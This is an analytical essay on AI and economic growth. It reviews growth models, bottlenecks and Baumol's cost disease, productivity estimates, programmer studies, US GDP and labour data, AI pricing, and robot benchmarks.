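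This is decent evidence that σ has been below 1, but it is less clear that σ would stay there. The estimates come from an economy where machines could not do most cognitive work, and over a long period firms can redesign a product to avoid a scarce task. For example, grocers employed assistants to fetch each item before supermarkets had customers do it themselves.

### Bottlenecks and Baumol's cost disease

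A bottleneck task, or weak link, is an unautomated task that output depends on. Suppose machines make half of all tasks ten times as productive and leave the other half unchanged. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and no workers switch tasks, output rises by 82%. A further tenfold improvement in the same half adds only another 9%. After that, nearly all further growth has to come from improving the other half.

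The economist William Baumol explained why work that machines have not improved becomes relatively more expensive in such an economy. Performing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did in 1800. But musicians could take other jobs, so their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen, and concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. In the example above, the improved half of tasks falls from 50% of all spending to 9%. People in this economy are richer, because it produces as much of the slow services as before and far more of everything else. But they spend most of their money on things that machines have not made cheaper, such as nursing care. Anyone whose income did not keep up with those prices would not feel that they lived in abundance.

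Jones and Tonetti apply the model to two AI scenarios. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of output by cost. That would raise output by half if σ is 0.5, and by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

These results leave out what people who lose cognitive jobs could produce in other work. If all of them moved into the remaining, mostly physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, with nothing else changed, output would double with σ at 0.5 and rise by about 48% with σ at 0.3. So even a perfect AI without robots would fall far short of a tenfold rise in output from automating cognitive work. The rest would have to come from the AI's inventions, including robots.

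### Machines that build machines

The simplest route to explosive growth is to automate all of production and reinvest the proceeds. Today a firm that keeps buying machines without hiring people gains less from each one, because a clerk with a second computer does not do twice the work. If machines need no people at all, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Output then grows at the rate:

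*g* = *sB* − *d*

Here *s* is the share of output that goes into new machines, *B* is a year's output divided by the value of all machines and buildings, and *d* is the share of those machines and buildings that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti's figures for the present economy are 20% for *s*, 0.4 for *B* (capital worth two and a half years of output) and 5% for *d*. These give growth of 3% a year, no faster than their model economy already grows. For growth to reach 30% with the same share reinvested, *B* would have to rise to 1.75, so the average machine would have to produce its own value in about seven months instead of 30. If the economy reinvested half its output, the average machine could take about 17 months and growth would still reach 30%.

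Full automation therefore removes the limit that labour places on growth, but the speed of growth still depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed several strands of this literature and concluded that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. For this to happen, machines must do every essential task, including mining, construction and repairs, and no other input to production can be in fixed supply. If land or ores run short, each additional machine again adds less output than the last.

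### Research that speeds itself up

The other way automation could multiply output is by speeding up the discovery of ideas. Over the long run, output per person grows because people find better ways to do things, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Growth in ideas has therefore depended on a growing number of researchers, and AI could add researchers much faster than population growth does. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the standard argument that better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms.

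Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a condition for this loop to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people:

λη > β

β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. η measures how much an advance increases the work each chip can do, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. The condition requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the supply of AI researchers. This is the same test as in the earlier example, where the loop would fail because a month of progress produced only another half month.

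Tadepalli adds the condition that the share of research tasks AI can do must also grow quickly enough. Otherwise, more and more AI researchers would be waiting for people to finish the remaining tasks. Without efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips would have to cover a growing number of tasks. The returns for efficiency and capability must each exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22), and both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons, so it shares their weaknesses. The model also leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of those could stop an acceleration that the model allows.

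Epoch AI also raises the concern that research may not divide well among many workers. Some experiments can't start until others have finished, so a million AI researchers might be only slightly faster than a hundred thousand. This makes λ smaller in the formula.

More chips could make up for weak returns to software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself. The estimates are about 50% for software, 65% when AI also improves chip technology and 80% when it helps to produce more chips. These are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. The later loops are stronger, but they are slower because they need factories.

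Rapid progress in AI research does not make anyone richer until it affects the production of other things. Trammell and Korinek found that automating research would speed up the change to faster growth, but might not cause it unless production were also automated. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion, Jones and Jones had earlier modelled how growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but warned that bottlenecks might prevent it.

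Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a more optimistic result by linking the sectors. In their model, an advance in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of research tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Infinite output is impossible, so this means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. They say that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads across tasks fast enough, so they disagree with the cautious models more about the speed of automation than about whether bottlenecks exist.

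Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that lets users try such assumptions. It combines a model of how computing power produces better AI, a model of which tasks that AI can automate, and a growth model in which people decide how much to invest. It also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of building up capital quickly, whereas many simpler models let an economy turn savings into factories instantly. A run that produces explosive growth shows what would follow from the user's inputs, but it does not make those inputs any more likely.

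### Jones's case for a slow acceleration

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, accepts that AI could eventually cause explosive growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he argues that weak links, the tasks machines can't yet do, will delay it. A desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Growth accelerates a great deal only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

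Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate when this might happen by studying past automation. They found that machines have improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people have, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. They then ran two simulations of the future, one assuming that machines keep improving at the rate seen across US business, and the other that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

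| | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Annual growth in income per person | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | About 7 times as high in 2050 |

In the computer-industry version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti call this slow, which it is for an explosion, but income per person would rise tenfold in under 30 years, which is extraordinary by ordinary standards. The dates shouldn't be taken literally, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, which the real economy did not have. But even with these weak links, output in this version would reach the level that abundance requires within one person's working life. In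 the other version, that would take most of a century, only slightly faster than the 116 years needed at a constant 2% growth rate.

The historical numbers are fragile. No statistical office counts automated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in past decades, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halved ChatGPT's automation rate for private business, their lower bound for how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft. In the March version's faster simulation, growth approaches 10% in 2040. In July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cited 13%, apparently from a later version.

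Bayesian Investor, a blogger who accepts much of Jones's reasoning, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The table suggests why the timing matters. If AI automates 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, it will have automated a third of today's human tasks after ten years. Reaching half in that time would require automating about 7% of the remaining tasks each year, well above the rate in the simulation that Jones and Tonetti treat as extreme. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for AI that beats top experts imply a far higher rate for cognitive tasks, if firms adopt it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists and AI companies largely to weak links, but at least part of it comes from a simpler disagreement about how quickly AI will improve and spread.

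#### Tasks that stay human

Machines may never take over some work. Jones and Tonetti offer as examples helping a confused dementia patient through the night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport, though they claim only that people will keep doing such work for several decades. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in their model eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

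That rules out endless explosive growth but not abundance. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023. Putting that figure, a labour share of 58% and σ = 0.3 into their formulas gives a ceiling of about 18 times today's output per person if 3% of tasks stay human, and between eight and nine times if 5% do. Under these assumptions, a small difference in the share of tasks that stay human therefore determines whether a tenfold rise is possible. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling would be much higher.

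Checking AI's work could be one of the last human tasks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that doing measurable work will cost almost nothing, while checking it will still take scarce human time. Firms would then have a reason to use unchecked work, and measured output could be high but have little real value. If so, growth statistics could overstate how well people live. The argument is persuasive for legal advice or medical care, but weaker where machines can do the checking, as Lean does for mathematical proofs.

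A bottleneck also attracts effort to automate it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, models an economy in which production generates the data AI needs to learn more tasks. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, this economy ends up fully automated in the long run. A likely reason is that the scarce tasks absorb a growing share of activity and so produce the data needed to automate them. The high prices Baumol described would have a similar effect, because whoever automates an expensive task stands to earn more. Neither argument applies to work that people want done by a person, such as playing football.

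### From under 1% to 20% in one framework

Forecasts for the next ten years use simpler arithmetic. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by less than 1% over a decade. Using the same framework, Merali (2025) estimated about 20% in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Both estimates rely on Hulten's theorem, under which the overall gain is roughly the cost saving in one part of the economy multiplied by that part's share of total cost.

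Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on growth by multiplying four numbers. An earlier study had estimated that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. Experiments with call-centre staff and writers suggested an average saving of 27% on labour. Labour made up 57% of the cost of the affected tasks. The product of these three numbers is 3.1%. The fourth is the share of affected tasks that firms would find it profitable to automate within ten years. *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast from the research network CEPR, puts Acemoglu's result at about 0.07 percentage points of growth a year, or 0.7% over the decade, which implies that the fourth number is about 23%.

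Merali ran a new experiment to replace the 27%. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, averaging 26 minutes each. Some worked without AI, and the rest each had one of 13 models. Participants earned a fixed amount per acceptable task, and those with AI earned 81% more per minute, not counting bonuses for quality. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected this five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, which made workers with AI 175% more productive than workers without it (1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.75). He left out the profitability step because running AI costs little compared with professional wages. His calculation is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or 19.9%.

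The theorem uses the saving in cost, however. A productivity gain of 175% means working 2.75 times as fast, which saves 64% of the time, not 175%. No saving can exceed 100%, so with Merali's other inputs this method can't give more than 11.3%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Version | Saving on affected tasks | Affected tasks worth automating | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
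| Acemoglu | 27% | About 23% | 0.7% |
| The same, with all affected tasks worth automating | 27% | 100% | 3.1% |
| With the 81% speed-up from Merali's experiment | 45% | 100% | 5.1% |
| With five more years of better models | 64% | 100% | 7.2% |
| Merali's published figure | "175%" | 100% | 19.9% |

More than half of Merali's 20% comes from treating a speed-up as a saving. The corrected figure of 7.2% is still ten times Acemoglu's. It comes from simple multiplication, which leaves out that firms buy more of the tasks that have become cheaper. Including this effect, with σ at 0.5, raises the figure to just under 10%. Jones and Tonetti mention a reply to Acemoglu by Aghion and Bunel, who made different empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade.

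Merali was right to replace the 27%, which came from early models and a narrow set of jobs, but his own estimate also has weaknesses. AI clearly raised earnings on analytical tasks, but the gain on tasks that needed several steps with outside tools was small and could have been due to chance. The tasks were also short and came with clear instructions. But participants used a simple chat window with few tools, so the experiment probably understates what current agents can do.

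One of its results suggests that the approach may be too cautious. The best models scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical tasks when working alone, but people using them scored about 4.3, no better than people using weak models. A firm that let the AI do such tasks by itself would save more than the experiment measured.

Neither 23% nor 100% is a convincing figure for profitability. Merali is right that computing is cheap compared with a consultant's time, but firms also have to reorganise work, check results and deal with mistakes. Using Acemoglu's 23% in the corrected calculation would reduce the gain from 7.2% to 1.7%, so profitability is the most important of the disputed inputs.

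Both of them kept the 19.9% figure, which may be the least suitable input for judging AGI. It dates from 2023, and AGI would by definition affect most cognitive work. In the same podcast, the economist Anton Korinek says that Acemoglu's estimate reasonably described the AI of 2024, but objects to using it for later systems. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) likewise explains the range of published forecasts mainly by whether forecasters expect AGI. If AI saved 64% of the cost of all cognitive work, taken as a third of output, the gain would be about 21%, so Merali's total could be about right, but for a different reason.

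The method behind these figures takes the list of tasks as given and leaves out new inventions, including any that AI makes, so none of the figures is a forecast of what AGI would do to growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, gives modest, substantial and extreme scenarios up to 2030 rather than relying on one assumption about future AI. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030.

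### Measurements that would decide between the models

The most informative number would be the share of remaining human work, measured by cost, that machines take over each year. In Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if that rate starts above about 1.75% a year and every task can eventually be automated. Their estimate of the past rate is 1.7%, which is too close to the threshold to settle whether growth will explode, especially since the estimate comes from ChatGPT. A sustained rate of 5% or more would put the economy beyond their faster simulation. Statistical agencies could measure the rate by asking the same firms each year which tasks people still do and what they cost.

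The share of income spent on the work AI already does would help show how large σ is. If tasks are hard to substitute, that share should fall as AI gets cheaper, as it did for computers. If it rises instead, cheap AI is replacing other inputs and the bottlenecks are weaker than Jones thinks. Total spending on AI is a poor guide because it also rises when AI takes on new tasks.

For automated research, the most valuable measurement is how quickly the computing power needed for the same AI work falls. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration, more than all the other inputs combined. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. The feedback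 through the wider economy is even less certain, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Whitfill and Cunningham introduced on METR's site, lists measuring it as future work.

The last number is how long automated factories, robots and power plants would take to produce output equal to their own value. Growth stays ordinary if this takes 30 months, even with no people involved, but reaches 30% a year if it takes seven months.

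## What AI has done so far to productivity, prices and jobs

Growth models give different estimates of how much output rises when machines take over only part of the work. The first good measurements come from software development, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record most of what they do. So far, AI has helped them write far more code but ship only somewhat more software. Statistics for the US economy as a whole clearly show spending on AI equipment, but gains from using AI are still hard to find.

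### Trials with programmers

METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, is out of date, but it showed how badly people can misjudge their own productivity. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

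METR started a second trial in August 2025, with better AI tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the original group took 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, though both results could be due to chance. The low uplift figures mentioned earlier come from these results, which METR considers unreliable. AI enthusiasts stayed away, and between 30% and 50% of the programmers who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI would have helped with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without AI.

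Trials with set tasks avoid this problem because participants can't choose what to leave out. In Merali's experiment, AI made consultants, analysts and managers faster and raised the average grade for their work from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. But set tasks cover only part of a job, so such trials can't show whether a company produces more.

### A company that doubled its code changes

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests (proposed changes to the software) per engineer within a year. Colleagues normally review these changes before they become part of the product. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

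Not all of this increase came from AI. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave only about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither clearly rules out chance. They think the stricter methods remove some of AI's effect along with general changes over time, because the gain grew as developers used AI more, and everyone's use grew at the same time.

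The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features increased faster than routine maintenance, which suggests that developers did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output rose 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. Many large organisations depend on old software, so they may gain less than this company did.

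The extra code also had to go through review. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company made up most of the difference with AI reviewers, which checked 84% of changes by the end, up from 19%. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and commented on only 21%, down from 39%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sudden drop in quality. That measure would miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

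### From code to products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages, from lines of code to published releases. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

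| What the developer produces | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The increase in pull requests is much larger than the 1.46 that He and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the GitHub sample includes many people who program only occasionally, and AI helped less active developers more. Some of the increase may also come from people adopting a tool just as they start a new project, although Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing comparison users who were equally active at the time.

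The gain shrinks at each stage because people still do much of the later work. They have to decide which features belong together, test them, review them and take responsibility for a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate from the pattern in the table that the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces and the human work that follows is 0.25, so extra code is a very poor substitute for that work. For example, if writing code and everything after it mattered equally, unlimited code would raise output by only 26% at that elasticity.

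Some companies want to eliminate human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its coding agents, which forbids people to review code. Others insist that a person must remain accountable for each change. If AI review proves safe, software releases could increase much faster than they have so far, even if AI gets no better at writing code.

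Releasing more software does not necessarily benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not, and a growing share of them attract almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to find an audience. People also have limited time to use apps. The data leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

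### Productivity in the whole economy

US productivity (output per hour worked) outside farming and government rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter alone, because output rose quickly while hours barely changed. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

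The improvement in productivity growth since 2019 matters, but AI can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Growth was also no faster in the past year, when AI agents spread, than its average since 2019. BLS will probably revise the past year's figure up by two or three tenths of a percentage point, because the government has raised its estimate of output since the figure was published. At 2.2% a year, output per hour would still take 106 years to rise tenfold, compared with 155 years at 1.5%.

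US output has grown faster recently. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that this was the fastest pace in three years and that business spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8%. It attributes most of the rise in consumer spending to richer households whose shares had gained value.

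#### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to output even if its computers never do anything useful. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, note that AI has already affected US output through this investment, while its effect on productivity remains under debate. The ING economist Knightley calculates that spending on information processing equipment, software and data centres accounted for half of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports.

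Subtracting imports makes AI's measured contribution to growth much smaller. When a US company buys a $1 million server from abroad, national accountants add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for the import, so the purchase leaves output unchanged. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve Board economists that AI spending contributed 0.73 points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, and would have contributed more without imported parts. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and chips. That calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, most of which uses local labour.

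Imports of AI equipment do not by themselves reduce US GDP, because the same equipment also counts as investment. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, a Russian news report, nevertheless cites an estimate that these imports took 1.5 points off third-quarter growth and concludes that AI is holding the US economy back. Nor does all AI investment represent growth that would not otherwise have happened. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation of how little the rest of the economy added in early 2025, but without the AI boom, some of the money and workers would have gone elsewhere. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) writes that other construction by businesses has been falling since the start of 2025 and that spending on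 other equipment has barely grown in two years.

No official statistic measures how much output people produce with AI, but AI companies' revenue gives a rough idea. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year, or about 0.3% of US output, though some of their customers are abroad. If customers gained $3 of value for every dollar they paid, the total would be about 1% of US output. A gain of that size, spread over three or four years, would be hard to distinguish from normal swings in productivity.

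#### Adoption and profits

Surveys of workers show more AI use than surveys of firms. Rubinton and Patro report that 37% of US workers used generative AI in August 2025. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited a Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Both results can be right, because most firms are small and many employees use AI on their own initiative.

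Large companies are using AI more but often can't see a financial benefit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. AI may still have cut costs at the other 63%, because when every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition can force them all to pass the savings on to customers. In that case the benefit should eventually appear in prices.

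### Jobs for young workers

The clearest sign of an effect on employment comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use records from the payroll company ADP. In an August 2026 update to their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, up from a relative decline of 13% in the first version a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar fall, possibly because AI is good at what graduates learn from books and worse at what people learn on the job.

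Other events around the time of ChatGPT's release might also explain the decline. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change made software research more expensive. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to rule these out by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month, and by leaving out technology companies, and they still found the decline. This is good evidence against a general slump as the cause, but a company short of money might still cut junior analysts before junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI.

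Broader studies have found little or no effect. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of US occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had after earlier technologies arrived, and that part of the change began before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. It found no effect on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%, although users saved about 3% of their working time. Both studies mostly cover a period before capable agents, so they are weak evidence of AI's effects in 2026.

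The Stanford result and the broader studies are compatible because the affected group is small. About 12 million employed Americans are aged 22 to 25. If a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 19% decline in those jobs would be a loss of fewer than half a million, or about 0.3% of US employment. Many of the people affected will have found other work.

The latest general figures show slow hiring, not mass layoffs. According to The Tribune, employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, little changed from the month before, and had 7.5 million vacancies. In the third quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7%, while hours worked grew at only 0.1%. That gap would be consistent with AI doing some of the work, but also with a shortage of workers. Baker mentions deportations as one cause of labour shortages in construction.

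### Prices of AI and of everything else

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than an average word. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI tracked the price per token of reaching a fixed score on several benchmarks. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50.

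Customers can still end up paying more for a finished piece of work. At the company that doubled its pull requests, spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $20. He and colleagues call this a lower bound on the cost of the extra output because it excludes another AI tool and people's time. The developers had moved from tools that suggested a few lines to agents that wrote most of the change, so they were buying much more work. A typical US software developer earns about $11,000 a month, so even the higher bill is small if it really raises output by 46%.

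Whether the cost per task is falling depends on the task. Work that AI could already do last year costs much less now, while companies are spending all of the savings, and more, on harder work. Todd estimates that an hour-long coding task costs about $0.30 with AI, compared with $30 for a person. But he also found that the price of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026. If demand for AI keeps growing faster than the supply of chips, he expects the price of computing power to rise towards the value of the work it can do. AI labour would then become more expensive just as it became good enough to replace people.

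Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that US consumer prices were still rising in October. They were up 3.8% over the year, or 3.3% without food and energy, and both rates were higher than in September. AI has pushed some prices up. Baker notes that after falling for decades, prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter because of demand for chips.

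Official inflation figures do not show that any consumer price has fallen because of AI. This is weak evidence that AI has saved nothing, because its effect on most prices would still be small. If office work makes up a tenth of a product's cost and AI makes that work 20% cheaper, the price falls by 2%, which is less than the past year's inflation. The figures also largely miss free services such as chatbots. But Altman's version of abundance depends on a good life becoming much cheaper, and housing, food and transport have not begun to do so.

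### Whether diffusion takes decades

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive, even if models improve quickly. Developers first have to turn a better model into a reliable product, then people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their structure and rules to benefit from it. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories' productivity for about 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill and users demand evidence that a system is safe.

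The speed of adoption is the main evidence against them. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 40% of US employees used AI at work, double the share two years earlier. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, based on a program trained to recognise AI-written code. At the company with the doubling target, AI wrote almost no pull requests at the start of 2025 and about 90% by April 2026.

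Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the surveys by arguing that many users hardly use AI. They point out that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Revenue is harder to dismiss, because occasional users pay little. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. That pace can't last, since two more years of it would take revenue from $100 billion to $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of US output. But even the 2024 rate would bring revenue to about $1 trillion by mid-2028, which would be very hard to reconcile with the view that AI's effects will take decades.

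Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, and the evidence so far supports them on organisations but not on individuals. People start using AI within months because it runs on computers they already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. Companies take longer to benefit, which researchers have compared to the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which paid off only where companies also reorganised their work. Appel and colleagues found that business customers cared more about what AI could do than about its price, and that some may need to do expensive work on their data before AI can use it. Adoption also varies between countries. Relative to the size of its working-age population, Singapore uses Claude 4.6 times as much as expected, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much.

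Unlike electricity, AI may be able to speed up its own adoption. Appel and colleagues credit Korinek with the observation that AI could work out how to use AI well, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies. An AI agent might be able to clean up a company's records or replace its outdated software, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. There is little sign of this yet at the company that doubled its pull requests, since AI helped least with its oldest code.

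## Robots, chips and electricity as limits on output

AI has changed office work and programming the most so far, but most of what households buy also takes physical work. Housing made up about 33% of US household spending in 2024, transport 17%, food 13% and health care 8%, or 71% together, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey. If AI cut the price of these four by a fifth and made everything else free, the same income would buy about 1.8 times as much, far short of the tenfold benchmark for abundance.

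Not all of that 71% pays for physical work. Part of rent pays for land, hospitals employ many administrators, and US farmers receive only about 16 cents of each dollar Americans spend on food. Employment is another way to measure physical work. By a rough count from the Bureau's occupational statistics, about 40% of US employees work in transport, food preparation, factories, construction, repair, cleaning, and personal or health support. Counting nurses and police officers, who do part of their work by hand, would raise that share. Worldwide, farming alone employs about a quarter of workers.

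### Robots in tests

Most claims about robots come from the companies and laboratories that built them. The BEHAVIOR Challenge is one of the better outside checks on these claims. Stanford (2026) describes the latest edition as 100 full-length household tasks in seven simulated scenes, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has to finish each task within 1.5 times the average time people took.

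The 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective, reports that it completed 12.4% of its attempts on the private test. The 2026 runner-up completed 41.2%, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 edition had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison, since the 2025 winners entered again. On the 50 tasks common to both years, their score with partial credit rose from 0.260 to 0.371. They still placed only ninth, so the field as a whole improved a great deal in a year.

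Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots succeed at 12% of "real household tasks". This figure appears to be the 2025 result on the BEHAVIOR benchmark, because eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces it there. If so, it comes from a simulator and is out of date.

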